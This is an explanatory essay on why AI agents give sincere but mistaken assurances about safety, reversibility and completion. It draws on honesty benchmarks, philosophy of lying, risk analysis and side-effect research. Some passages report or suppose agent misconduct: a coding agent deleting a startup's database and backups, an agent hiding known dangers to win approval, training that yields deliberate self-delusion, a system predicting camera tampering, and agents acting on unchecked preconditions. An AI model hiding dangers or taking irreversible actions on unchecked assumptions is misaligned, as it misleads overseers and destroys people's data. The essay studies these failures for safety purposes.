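# Sincere but mistaken assurances from AI agents about the safety and success of their actions

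## What is a sincere but mistaken assurance?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It might run a command, edit a file, call a web service or move a robot, then use the result to decide what to do next. People who give work to an agent depend on it to tell them correctly whether an action will do harm, whether the action can be undone, and whether the job is done. When the agent tells them that an action is harmless or reversible, or that the job is done, it is giving an assurance, which is a statement offered for someone else to rely on. An assurance is sincere if the speaker believes it, even if it is false.

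Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its cloud bill. The agent finds a storage volume (a virtual disk rented from a provider) that holds an old database. It lists the backups, sees one from the previous night, and tells the engineer in charge that deleting the volume is safe because a backup exists. The agent believes this because it does not know that the backup is stored on the same volume. The engineer approves, and the deletion destroys both the database and its backup.

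The exchange is invented, but the storage arrangement is real. The cloud provider Railway warns customers in its guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Google Cloud's *About backups* says that one of its storage services keeps backups in separate vaults, so a customer who has lost the volume can restore them to a new one. The same sentence from the agent would therefore be true at one provider and false at the other. In April 2026, a startup called PocketOS lost its live database to an AI coding agent in this way, along with the backups stored on the same volume, as TechSpot reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*.

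The premise in the invented message was correct, since a backup did exist at the time. The agent's mistake was its unstated assumption that the backup would still exist after the volume was gone.

### What each assurance needs from the world

The word "safe" in the agent's message runs together claims that depend on different facts.

Deleting the volume is harmless only if nothing that anyone cares about depends on it. No running service can be reading from it, no second environment can be sharing it, and no accountant can need last year's invoices from it. Calling the deletion harmless is therefore a claim about everything connected to the volume, including connections that nobody has written down. A single dependency would show that the claim is false, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it is true, because an agent searches only where it knows to look.

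A deletion is reversible only if an intact copy survives and someone with the right permissions can restore it where the company needs it before the loss causes harm. Railway's volume backups, for example, can be restored only into the same project and environment, and the daily ones expire after six days. Even a flawless restoration returns the data as they stood when the backup ran, so a company with daily backups may lose most of a day's orders. Railway tells its customers that "a backup you have never restored is unverified", and recommends restoring a portable copy into a scratch database as a trial, then noting how long that took and how old the copy was. An engineer then knows what "reversible" means for that database, such as forty minutes of work and eleven hours of lost entries. A claim that something is irreversible can also be wrong. PocketOS first understood from Railway that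 neither the database nor any backup was recoverable, but within the week Tom's Hardware reported, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, that the data were back.

The job is complete only if the state that the task called for holds at the end. The AI company Anthropic, in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. The transcript is the full record of the attempt, including the agent's messages, its tool calls, the results the tools returned, and its written reasoning, if saved. The outcome is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

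One of the three assurances can be true while another is false. In the invented case, the deletion was complete and irreversible, and it was harmless only if nobody wanted the old data. Completeness is usually the easiest to check, because someone can look at the result. Checking reversibility requires a trial restoration beforehand, which few people run for routine work.

The invented transcript would contain the command that listed the backups, a reply with a date stamp, and the message to the engineer. It would not include the backup's location, the one fact that made the message false. Part of the reason may lie outside the model. For testing, Anthropic defines an agent as a model together with its harness, the software that passes the model's tool calls out and the results back in. If the backup tool returns only dates, the model won't learn the location unless it looks elsewhere.

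### Lying, honesty and accuracy

The engineer who has lost a database may well ask whether the agent lied. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on a definition from philosophy: to lie is to make a statement that one believes to be false, intending the receiver to accept it as true. Honesty then depends on whether the statement matches the speaker's belief, while accuracy depends on whether that belief is true, regardless of what the speaker says.

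Accuracy and honesty are separate, and one can rise while the other falls. Across 27 language models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are not a guide to current ones. They still show why a high score for factual correctness is poor evidence of honesty, although developers have sometimes presented such scores as evidence of it.

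The table shows the four combinations of answers to the two questions for an agent that wants to delete a volume and tells the engineer that the backup will survive.

| | What the agent believes is true | What the agent believes is false |
|---|---|---|
| **It says what it believes** | It believes that the backup will survive. The backup is in a separate vault, and it does survive. | It believes that the backup will survive. The backup is on the volume and goes with it. |
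| **It says the opposite** | It has read that the backup will go with the volume, but wants approval. The backup goes. | It believes that the backup will go with the volume, but wants approval. The backup is in a separate vault and survives. |

The top right cell is the honest error, a false statement that the speaker believes. The bottom left cell is an ordinary successful lie. The engineer reads the same false sentence in both cases and loses the same data.

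The bottom right cell looks odd because the liar has told the truth. Philosophers know this case from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, wants to mislead his interrogators about where a comrade is. He thinks the man is with his cousins but says he is in the cemetery, where he in fact is. On the traditional definition Ibbieta lied, because the speaker must believe the statement is false, but it need not be. Ibbieta told the truth partly by luck, since his comrade could have been in many places. But someone who is wrong about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a backup will survive, and says the opposite of what he thinks must say something true. So checking a statement against the facts cannot by itself show whether the speaker was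 honest.

An agent can also deceive without lying. Suppose it knows that the backup will be lost with the volume, but writes only that there is a backup from last night. The statement is true and the agent believes it, but if the agent wrote it to make the engineer think the data could be recovered, it was trying to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a palter. The invented agent in the opening could have sent the same message in good faith.

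### Taking care, and being right as often as one claims

Comparing S, B and T does not distinguish an honest error made after a thorough search from one made after no search at all. In *Truth and Truthfulness*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2002) calls the missing quality accuracy. It is one of two "virtues of truth" that he names, qualities that people show in wanting to know the truth, finding it out and passing it on. The other, sincerity, is the disposition to tell others what one really believes. Accuracy is the disposition to take care over what one comes to believe, which means looking for the best evidence one can get and weighing it fairly. According to the New York Review of Books' account of the book, this duty of accuracy applies only "within reasonable limits". For example, an engineer is unlikely to want an agent to run a trial restoration before deleting every temporary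 file.

Williams uses "Accuracy" to mean a way of arriving at beliefs, whereas Ren and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean a match between belief and fact. A review of *Truth and Truthfulness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an example that shows the difference. Someone in a primitive society shouts a warning that a bear is coming, but it is an enemy in a bear suit. The speaker is sincere and has taken all the care one could ask for, yet the warning is false. An agent is in the same position if it reads in the provider's documentation that backups survive deletion, and the documentation is out of date. If it never opened the documentation, it may have Sincerity but it lacks Accuracy. Levine remarks in *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities* that sincerity is not much good when the beliefs are fantasies, and that there is equally little point in working out how things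 are and then keeping it to oneself.

Calibration is a separate measure of how closely a speaker's stated confidence matches how often the claims turn out to be right. For example, a well-calibrated speaker is right about nine times in ten when claiming 90% confidence. Calibration is measured over many claims, so one mistaken assurance is weak evidence about it. If a well-calibrated agent gives each of a hundred deletions a 90% chance of being reversible, about ten should turn out to be irreversible. If the agent instead says without qualification that all hundred are reversible and ten are not, it was overconfident, though it may have been honest every time.

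An agent can be well calibrated on average and still serve one customer badly. Suppose an agent always says with 95% confidence that a backup will survive the deletion of a volume. It does 95% of its work at providers that store backups separately, and the rest at a provider that keeps them on the volume. Its confidence is exactly right overall, but its claim is wrong every time at the last provider, and an engineer there who reads "95%" has no way of knowing that.

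### In what sense a model believes something

All of this depends on the word "belief", and there is a serious objection to applying it to a language model. A model generates text from patterns learned in training and from the text it is given. Ren and colleagues accept that if nothing in that process amounts to believing, a model cannot lie. By the same reasoning, it could not make an honest mistake either, and a false assurance would be only false output.

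Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use the word "belief" but explain why it fits language models badly. One reason is that a model's apparent beliefs shift with the context. When they gave Google's Gemini standing instructions saying that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it held to that identity so firmly that they thought the instructions had changed what it believed. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. A line in a company's project notes saying that all volumes have off-site backups might affect an agent in the same way. Another reason is that nobody is sure what a model wants. An observer can guess what a dog believes from what it does, because it is safe to assume that the dog wants the food. With a model, both the beliefs and the wants are uncertain. In plain conversation a model also only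 talks, so when it contradicts itself, there is no other behavior to show which statement it meant.

As a working definition, researchers count whatever a model consistently affirms and acts on as its belief, and leave open whether anything more lies behind it. Ren and colleagues take a model's belief to be the answer it gives to a neutral question when it is under no pressure to lie, provided that the answer stays the same on repetition and fits its answers to related questions. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will also send a traveller to Paris when he asks the way to the capital. Smith and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, say that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief lets an observer predict its behaviour.

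This notion suits agents better than chatbots, because an agent's actions can be compared with what it says. If an agent says that the backup will survive but quietly copies the database elsewhere before deleting the volume, the copying is evidence that it doesn't believe what it said. Deleting the volume without making a copy is consistent with believing that the backup will survive, but also with not caring about the data.

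An agent may also lack a definite belief about some details. Smith and colleagues give the example of a man who says that he left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed, in the cupboard or in a coat pocket. Similarly, the agent that saw a date stamp believed that there was a backup, but it may not have had a settled belief about where. If it would have said "in separate storage" every time it was neutrally asked, it held a false belief. If its answers would have varied, Ren and colleagues would record no belief about the location, and the agent would have told the engineer that the deletion was safe without a settled view on the one fact that determined whether it was.

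## How much harm can honesty prevent when the agent's beliefs are wrong?

An honest agent tells the engineer about every danger it notices. It cannot tell her about the dangers it has missed, so some of the actions it calls safe will do harm. How many depends on three shares. Let p be the share of the agent's proposed actions that would do harm, m the share of those harmful actions that it reports as safe, and f the share of harmless actions that it reports as dangerous. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the risk that remains after the agent has said "safe":

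P(harm | "safe") = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The top line counts the harmful actions that the agent calls safe, and the bottom line counts all the actions that it calls safe.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions to an engineer, 2% of which would do harm, and it raises a false alarm about 5% of the harmless ones. It then calls 9,310 of the 9,800 harmless actions safe. If it is honest but overlooks 10% of the harmful actions, it also calls 20 of those 200 safe and warns the engineer about the other 180. Of the 9,330 assurances she receives, 20 are false, or 0.21%.

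If an agent notices just as many dangers but hides half of them, it overlooks 20 harmful actions and keeps quiet about 90 more, so m rises to 55%. The engineer then hears "safe" 9,420 times, and 110 of those assurances are false, which is 1.2%, or about 12 in every 1,000. Making this agent honest would remove roughly 10 of the 12. Only better knowledge would remove the other two, because the agent does not know those actions are harmful.

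More generally, if an agent overlooks a share q of dangers and hides a share h of those it notices, then m = q + h(1 − q). In the table, p is 2%, f is 5%, and q varies.

| Share of dangers overlooked | Harmful actions per 1,000 called safe: honest agent | Harmful actions per 1,000 called safe: agent that hides half of what it notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 10.7 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 11.7 |
| 50% | 10.6 | 15.9 |
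| 90% | 19.0 | 20.0 |

Without a report from the agent, 20 in every 1,000 actions would do harm. An honest agent that overlooks 90% of dangers prevents little of this harm, and an honest agent that overlooks 50% is nearly as risky as a lying agent that overlooks 10%. Honesty makes the most difference when an agent notices almost all dangers, so the case for honesty should get stronger as agents understand more.

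The same honest agent's assurances are also less reliable in riskier work. If 10% of the proposed actions would do harm instead of 2%, about 12 of every 1,000 actions it calls safe are harmful, the same rate as for the lying agent in the 2% case. Small risks also add up. If each action called safe has a 0.21% chance of being harmful and the errors are independent, a run of 1,000 such actions has about an 88% chance of including at least one harmful one.

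The formula ignores severity, so losing a temporary file counts as much as losing a customer database. An agent that hides dangers to win approval would presumably hide those that would have made the engineer refuse, and these are likely to be serious. The formula may therefore understate the value of honesty.

### A report cannot contain more than the agent has learned

Information theory has a general result that covers this situation, called the data processing inequality. Let W be the state of the world, L everything the agent has learned that bears on it, and R the agent's report. If the world affects the report only through what the agent has learned, then

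I(W; R) ≤ I(W; L)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The agent cannot add information about W by summarizing, rewording or reasoning about L.

If the backup tool in the hypothetical deletion returned only a date stamp, honesty alone could not have led the agent to report the backup's location. Thinking longer might have helped if the agent already knew the location, for example from reading the provider's documentation, but had failed to connect it with the task. Otherwise, the agent needed to get new information.

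An agent's report can also leave out some of what the agent has learned. Suppose an agent puts the risk of one deletion at 0.1% and of another at 4%, and calls both safe. It may be sincere each time, but it has omitted a difference that the engineer could have used. The inequality also doesn't limit what she can work out by adding her own knowledge. If the agent writes that the tool lists a backup from last night but that it hasn't checked where the backup is stored, an engineer who knows the provider can stop the deletion. Honesty then protects her from a danger the agent missed, because the agent disclosed a gap in its knowledge.

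### When the whole analysis is wrong

Sometimes an agent gives a number. Say it sincerely puts the risk of an action at one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a number like this is really the probability of disaster *given that the reasoning behind it is sound*. Writing X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, the probability that the engineer wants is

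P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | ¬A)·P(¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent's analysis is flawed, and that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. Sound reasoning then contributes 0.99 in a million and flawed reasoning contributes 10 in a million, for a total of about 11 in a million. More than nine-tenths of the risk comes from the chance that the agent has misunderstood the system. If it refined its estimate from one in a million to one in a billion, the total would fall only from 11 to 10 in a million.

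The 1% is an illustration, but Ord and colleagues give some reasons to think that flaws are not much rarer than that in careful human work. One study they cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received the scrutiny the top ones do. Ord and colleagues also estimate, from studies of hospital drug charts, that staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of administrations, although lives depend on it. These figures describe human work, so they are weak evidence of any particular agent's error rate.

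Long arguments have more steps that could be wrong. Before physicists started up the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared that it might produce a form of matter that would turn the whole Earth into more of the same matter. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues point out that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, which is far larger than the estimated risk.

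"Probing the Improbable" divides flaws in risk assessments into failures of theory, model and calculation. An agent assessing a deletion might misread a date (calculation), wrongly assume that the provider stores backups separately (model), or misunderstand how backups work in general (theory). Rechecking the dates would catch only the misreading. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat.

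Doubt about an analysis should raise the risk estimate most when the stated risk is very small. Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, the true risk might be lower than the stated one as well as higher. But when the stated risk is one in a million, almost any other value is higher, so doubt pushes the estimate up. When the stated risk is 10%, the same doubt hardly matters. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case, a physicist's spoken remark that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Any realistic chance of a mistake in the reasoning is so much larger that a judge can learn almost nothing from the exponent.

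A second, independent argument reduces the risk that an assurance is wrong, so an assurance can be good enough even though every argument might be flawed. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. An agent that repeats its own reasoning has not supplied an independent argument, because it may repeat the same false assumption. A trial restoration of the backup comes much closer to providing one.

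The residual risk worked out earlier does not always need this correction. If someone has measured m from an agent's past record, that record already includes the cases in which the agent's whole analysis was wrong. The correction is needed when the agent has reached its numbers by argument, or when it brings a good record into an unfamiliar environment.

### Choosing the action that looks safest

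An agent that has to free up disk space may consider ten ways of doing it and propose the one that looks safest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that choosing this way produces a systematic error even when each estimate is unbiased. The paper is about choosing the option with the highest estimated value, but the same argument applies to choosing the one with the lowest estimated risk.

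Suppose that each of the ten ways carries an expected loss of $1,000, and that the agent's estimates follow a bell curve centered on that figure with a standard deviation of $300. The lowest of the ten estimates will usually be well below the true figure. In Smith and Winkler's results, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, the average gap is 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options and 1.54 for ten. The agent would therefore sincerely report an expected loss of about $540, on average, for an action that carries $1,000, even though none of its ten estimates was biased.

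The proof is short. Let r be the true risk of an action and e its estimated risk. Let c be the action that the agent chooses and s the action that is really safest. Then

r(c) − e(c) ≥ r(s) − e(c) ≥ r(s) − e(s)

The left-hand inequality holds because no action has a lower true risk than s, and the right-hand one because no action has a lower estimate than c. Since the estimates are right on average, r(s) − e(s) averages zero. The agent therefore underestimates the risk of its chosen action by an average of zero or more.

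The effect is largest when the options are equally risky. If one option is clearly safer than the rest, the agent will usually pick it because it really is safer. The effect shrinks as the options move further apart, but more slowly than the original paper suggested. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average gap of 0.54 standard deviations for three options spaced one standard deviation apart, instead of the 0.22 originally printed. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the gap is 0.07. The effect is also weaker when the estimates share an error. If the agent is wrong about the storage system as a whole, all ten estimates are wrong in the same direction, and choosing among them adds little further error.

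Choosing the option that looks best also tends to favor whatever the agent understands least. As the blogger titotal explains in *The best cause will disappoint you*, an option can look best simply because its estimate is more uncertain and so more likely to be far from the truth. An unfamiliar deletion command might look safer than a familiar one for this reason.

Something similar happens when the agent simply judges each plan "safe" or "dangerous". Suppose all ten ways of freeing the space would do harm, and the agent has an independent 10% chance of missing the danger in each. The chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An agent that keeps searching until a plan passes its own check will therefore often find a harmful one.

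Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate toward what is typical for actions of that kind, and to pull harder when the estimate is noisier. If true losses average $1,000 and vary as much as the noise does, the estimate of $540 should become $770. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities for this calculation, and it isn't obvious where they would come from. A candid agent can help by telling the engineer that it compared ten plans and how far apart their estimated losses were, which she could not learn from the winning plan alone.

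### The case for honesty

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines two properties besides honesty. An AI system is truthful if it states only what is true, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. The honest agent above gave 20 false assurances because it was not undeluded.

Their basic argument for truthful AI is that false statements do harm whether or not people believe them. People who believe a false assurance of safety act on it, while those who have learned to distrust the system also disbelieve its true statements and lose much of the use of it. They also argue that a system with bad aims would be easier to stop if it were truthful, because people could question it. They suggest asking the system whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading, a question that a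 system able to lie would answer with another lie.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, extend the argument to systems whose plans people cannot follow. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequences whose predicted video looks good. Some of those sequences would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. If people could get an honest answer about whether the diamond would still be there, they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

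Getting that answer is hard because people can train the system only on questions they can answer themselves. The system could do equally well in that training by translating what it has worked out into human terms or by predicting what a person watching the video would believe. The two approaches give different answers only when the video fools people, which is when the question matters. Christiano and colleagues had no training method that they could show would always produce a system that translates. They disagreed about the prospects, and Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

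Christiano and colleagues' definition of success also shows the limit of what honesty can do. It requires a solution to ensure that the system never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. Suppose a thief swapped the diamond for a perfect copy before anyone switched the system on, and the swap makes no difference to anything the camera will ever record. The system has had no reason to learn about the swap, since that would not improve its predictions. It answers that the diamond is on the pedestal, which meets the definition even though the owner has a fake.

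Evans and colleagues raise a more troubling possibility, which they call strategic delusion. If training rewards a system for making a false statement but punishes it for saying what it does not believe, the system can earn the reward and avoid the punishment by coming to believe the statement. Suppose developers trained the liar from the earlier example until it hid nothing, but kept rewarding it whenever an engineer approved its plan. It might learn to stop noticing the 90 dangers it used to hide. It would then overlook 55% of dangers and conceal none. Even a perfect test of honesty would not catch the problem, and 12 of every 1,000 actions it called safe would still be harmful.

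For this reason they think enforcing honesty alone would not be enough. They propose a standard against "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. An agent that had trained itself into ignorance would fail this standard if a comparable agent could have seen the danger. But the standard deliberately excuses a system if all its information supported the wrong conclusion, so some of the risk would remain even with perfect compliance.

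### Do people check an honest agent less?

Evans and colleagues argue that people could rely on what a truthful AI says without verifying it, which would save a lot of work where checking is difficult. But people who stop checking may miss the mistakes that an honest AI still makes. Whether this does more harm than good depends on how well the abandoned checks caught such mistakes.

In the earlier example, the liar called 110 harmful actions safe out of 10,000 proposals, and the honest agent called 20 safe. Suppose an engineer distrusts the liar, checks every assurance and catches 90% of the false ones. Eleven harmful actions get through. If she trusts the honest agent and checks nothing, 20 get through, though the same checks would reduce that to 2. So an honest agent can leave her worse off than a dishonest one if its honesty persuades her to stop checking. To do as well with the liar as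 she does by trusting the honest agent, she would have to catch about 82% of the liar's false assurances, which would mean checking more than 9,000 actions. Few people check routine work that thoroughly, and a liar would probably try to evade the checks.

Honest errors are generally easier to find and correct, because nobody is hiding them. An honest agent can tell an engineer where a belief came from, and Evans and colleagues note that knowing the source of a belief helps people to evaluate it. If the agent has said that a backup exists and the engineer asks where it is stored, the agent can admit that it never looked. Once someone finds the mistake, the agent has no reason to defend it.

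An error that nobody hides can still go unnoticed for a long time. Part of the safety case for the Brookhaven collider was that natural collisions at higher energies had been going on for ages without destroying the Earth. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence, because nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. By then, as Ord and colleagues report, the collider had been running for five years. Because the reasoning was open to inspection, Tegmark and Bostrom could repair the argument immediately, and their new estimate of the risk was even lower. Still, nobody had found the flaw before the collider started. Biologists likewise miscounted human chromosomes as 48 instead of 46 for more than 30 years.

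The reply therefore works best for mistakes that recur and can be undone. An engineer who loses a database and discovers that the provider kept its backups on the same volume can correct the agent before every later deletion, but the correction won't restore that database. If she has time to check only a few of an honest agent's assurances, she should check those about actions she could not reverse, before the agent acts.

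## Why do actions have effects that the agent's model of the environment leaves out?

An agent overlooks a danger when its model of the environment (what it takes to be true of the systems it acts on and of how they respond) leaves out something that its action will change. Every such model leaves something out. Researchers met this difficulty in the 1960s, when they first tried to write down in logic what an action does, and they came to divide it into three problems. One short command is enough to show them all. Suppose an agent has to free disk space on a company's server and deletes a 40-gigabyte file of old orders:

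`rm exports/orders-2024.csv`

### Three problems in one deletion

A program that reasons only from written rules can't tell from a rule that a command deletes a file whether the customer database is still there afterward. It needs another rule for the database, and more for the passwords, the web server and every other file. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes (1969) named this the frame problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They noted that n actions and m changeable facts might require mn rules, each stating that one action leaves one fact unchanged, so 50 commands and 10,000 facts could require 500,000 rules.

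The usual solution is to list what each action changes and assume that everything else stays as it was. Raymond Reiter put this into logic in 1991. For files, a simplified version of his rule is

Exists(f, after a) ⇔ Creates(a, f) ∨ (Exists(f, before a) ∧ ¬Deletes(a, f))

A file exists after an action if the action creates it, or if the file existed before and the action does not delete it. A program can rely on this rule only if its list of ways to delete a file is complete. If the list omits deleting the volume that stores the file, a program that deletes the volume will reason correctly from the list and still conclude, wrongly, that the backup on that volume exists. The agent in the invented cloud deletion made the same mistake, and PocketOS lost its backups because they were stored on the volume that was deleted.

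The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing everything that must be true for an action to work. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, be unbroken and fit each other, and the list of requirements has no obvious end. Similarly, the `rm` command deletes a file only if the agent has permission to change the folder, the disk accepts changes, and `rm` runs the standard program instead of a company script that moves files to a trash folder. Even then, the deletion may not free any space, because Linux keeps a file's data on the disk while a running program has the file open. An agent that saw the file vanish and reported 40 gigabytes freed would be sincerely mistaken about whether the task was complete. McCarthy proposed that a program should assume that the only obstacles are those it has reason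 to believe exist. An agent can't act without some such assumption, but making it doesn't help the agent notice when it is false.

Agents can also fail to check conditions that they know about. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested language models on 50 planning tasks, written in plain English, that stated every action's requirements. A hidden formal model decided whether each action was possible. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks when the models wrote a complete plan in advance, but no setup solved more than 40% when they acted step by step with tools for inspecting the current state. The step-by-step agents could have written the same plan from the task description and carried it out. They changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failed runs ended with an action whose requirements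 were not met. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and old, so these rates are a poor guide to the strongest current agents.

The ramification problem, which Jeffrey Finger named in a 1987 thesis, concerns an action's indirect effects. If the exports folder is synchronized with other machines, the orders also disappear from colleagues' laptops. If a nightly job reads the file to prepare invoices, the invoices stop. A description of `rm` wouldn't include these effects, because they come from how this company has set up its server.

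*Cognitive Wheels* (Dennett, 1984) describes an imaginary robot that learns its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knows this but has not worked out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb. Its successor is built to work out all the consequences of its actions, and the bomb goes off while it is still doing so. It had just proved that pulling the wagon would not change the color of the walls, and had started on a proof about the wagon's wheels.

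Language models have largely escaped the second robot's problem because they have learned from a vast amount of text what commands usually do. They don't need a rule stating that deleting a spreadsheet leaves the passwords alone. But they can still fail as the first robot did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to delete a file named `~` and erased the user's home directory, because the command line reads a bare `~` as shorthand for that directory. Any manual explains that shorthand, but other facts are specific to one machine. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command for clearing out old build files and rebuilding a program. What "clean" removes depends on a file in the project, so the command can delete only the build folder in one project and also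 delete the source code and its history in another. An agent that knows only what the command usually does won't foresee that loss unless it reads the file.

### Penalties for side effects

If nobody can list every effect in advance, perhaps an agent could learn to be wary of effects in general. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to move a box across a room. The robot may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way through, and it is indifferent to the vase because its designers didn't mention it. A penalty for broken vases would not cover everything else in the room, such as lamps, rugs or a cat. The paper therefore considers penalizing the robot for its impact on the environment as a whole.

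Such a penalty needs something to compare the outcome with. If the agent pays for any departure from the starting state, it has a reason to prevent changes that other people want. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), use the example of an agent that takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt, so that the diner waiting for it never gets to eat it. They compare the outcome instead with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and charge it for the situations that it can no longer bring about:

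d(s; b) = (1/N) · Σₓ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here s is the state after the action, b is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, and x runs over all N possible states. R(b, x) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from b to x. The agent maximizes its task reward minus β·d, where β sets how much side effects count.

The cloud volume holds both the database and its backup. Each can be present or gone, so there are four possible states. If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all four, since it can delete either item and recreate each from the other. Let R be 1 for a state the agent can reach and 0 otherwise. Deleting the volume actually destroys both items, and from there the agent can reach only the state it is already in. That removes three of the four states, so d = 0.75. With a reward of 1 for cutting the bill and β = 2, the deletion scores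 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent should leave the volume alone.

But the agent calculates d from its own model. It believes the backup will survive, so it expects to be able to restore the database and reach all four states again. It therefore gets d = 0, gives the deletion a score of 1, and goes ahead. Raising β would make no difference, because β multiplies d, which is zero.

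Now suppose the volume also holds the only copy of last year's invoices, and the agent does not know they exist. No state in its sum includes the invoices, so losing them adds nothing to the penalty, even if the agent is right about the backup.

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) use goals instead of states to measure side effects. Their agent is penalized when an action changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals, again compared with doing nothing. In small simulated worlds, the agent avoided side effects that its designers had not named, even when these other goals were randomly generated, so nobody has to guess which objects matter. An agent that learns by trial and error how well it can pursue each goal may also discover effects that were missing from its original model, but only by causing them, which is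 acceptable in a simulation and harmful in a live database. If an effect leaves no trace in anything the agent observes, its estimate for every goal stays the same and the penalty is zero.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) assume that the agent's model is incomplete. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, the agent learns after deployment which of its actions do unwanted harm, either by exploring on its own or from people who approve or reject its actions, correct it or show it what to do. The main task keeps priority, but the agent may give up a fixed amount of performance on it to avoid harm. For example, if the shortest plan takes 100 steps and the allowance is 15, the agent can choose the least harmful plan that takes at most 115. The approach reduced side effects in simulations, though different kinds of feedback biased what the agent learned in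 different ways.

Feedback can teach an agent which actions to avoid only if the people giving the feedback notice the harm and the agent can tell harmful cases from others. If the agent does not record where each volume's backups are stored, it cannot distinguish a volume that holds its own backups from one whose backups are elsewhere. A rejection after one bad deletion can then make the agent warier of deleting any volume, but cannot teach it which deletions to avoid.

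### Why an undo command may not undo

The agent's penalty was zero because it expected to restore the database. Whether an action can be undone depends on facts that appear in neither the original command nor the one meant to reverse it. According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), exact restoration is possible only if a copy survives, restoring it is permitted, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed data. If an agent publishes a customer list, it can delete the page but cannot make people forget what they read. If it enters an order by mistake and cancels it an hour later, other systems may already have reacted, and the goods may be on a truck.

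Waghmare and Sufi tested several undo procedures on small files, databases and web pages they had created for the tests. Git, the program most programmers use to track changes, stores each saved version as a commit, and a common way to undo a commit is to move back one step. When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, moving back one step took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place. In a database test, the agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table destroyed the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check that compared only the starting and final states would have passed.

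Even the effect of closing a browser tab depended on the browser and the type of text field. In the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but in Safari the box came back empty. All three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor. These tests show that such failures happen, but not how often, because Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to check particular claims about recovery.

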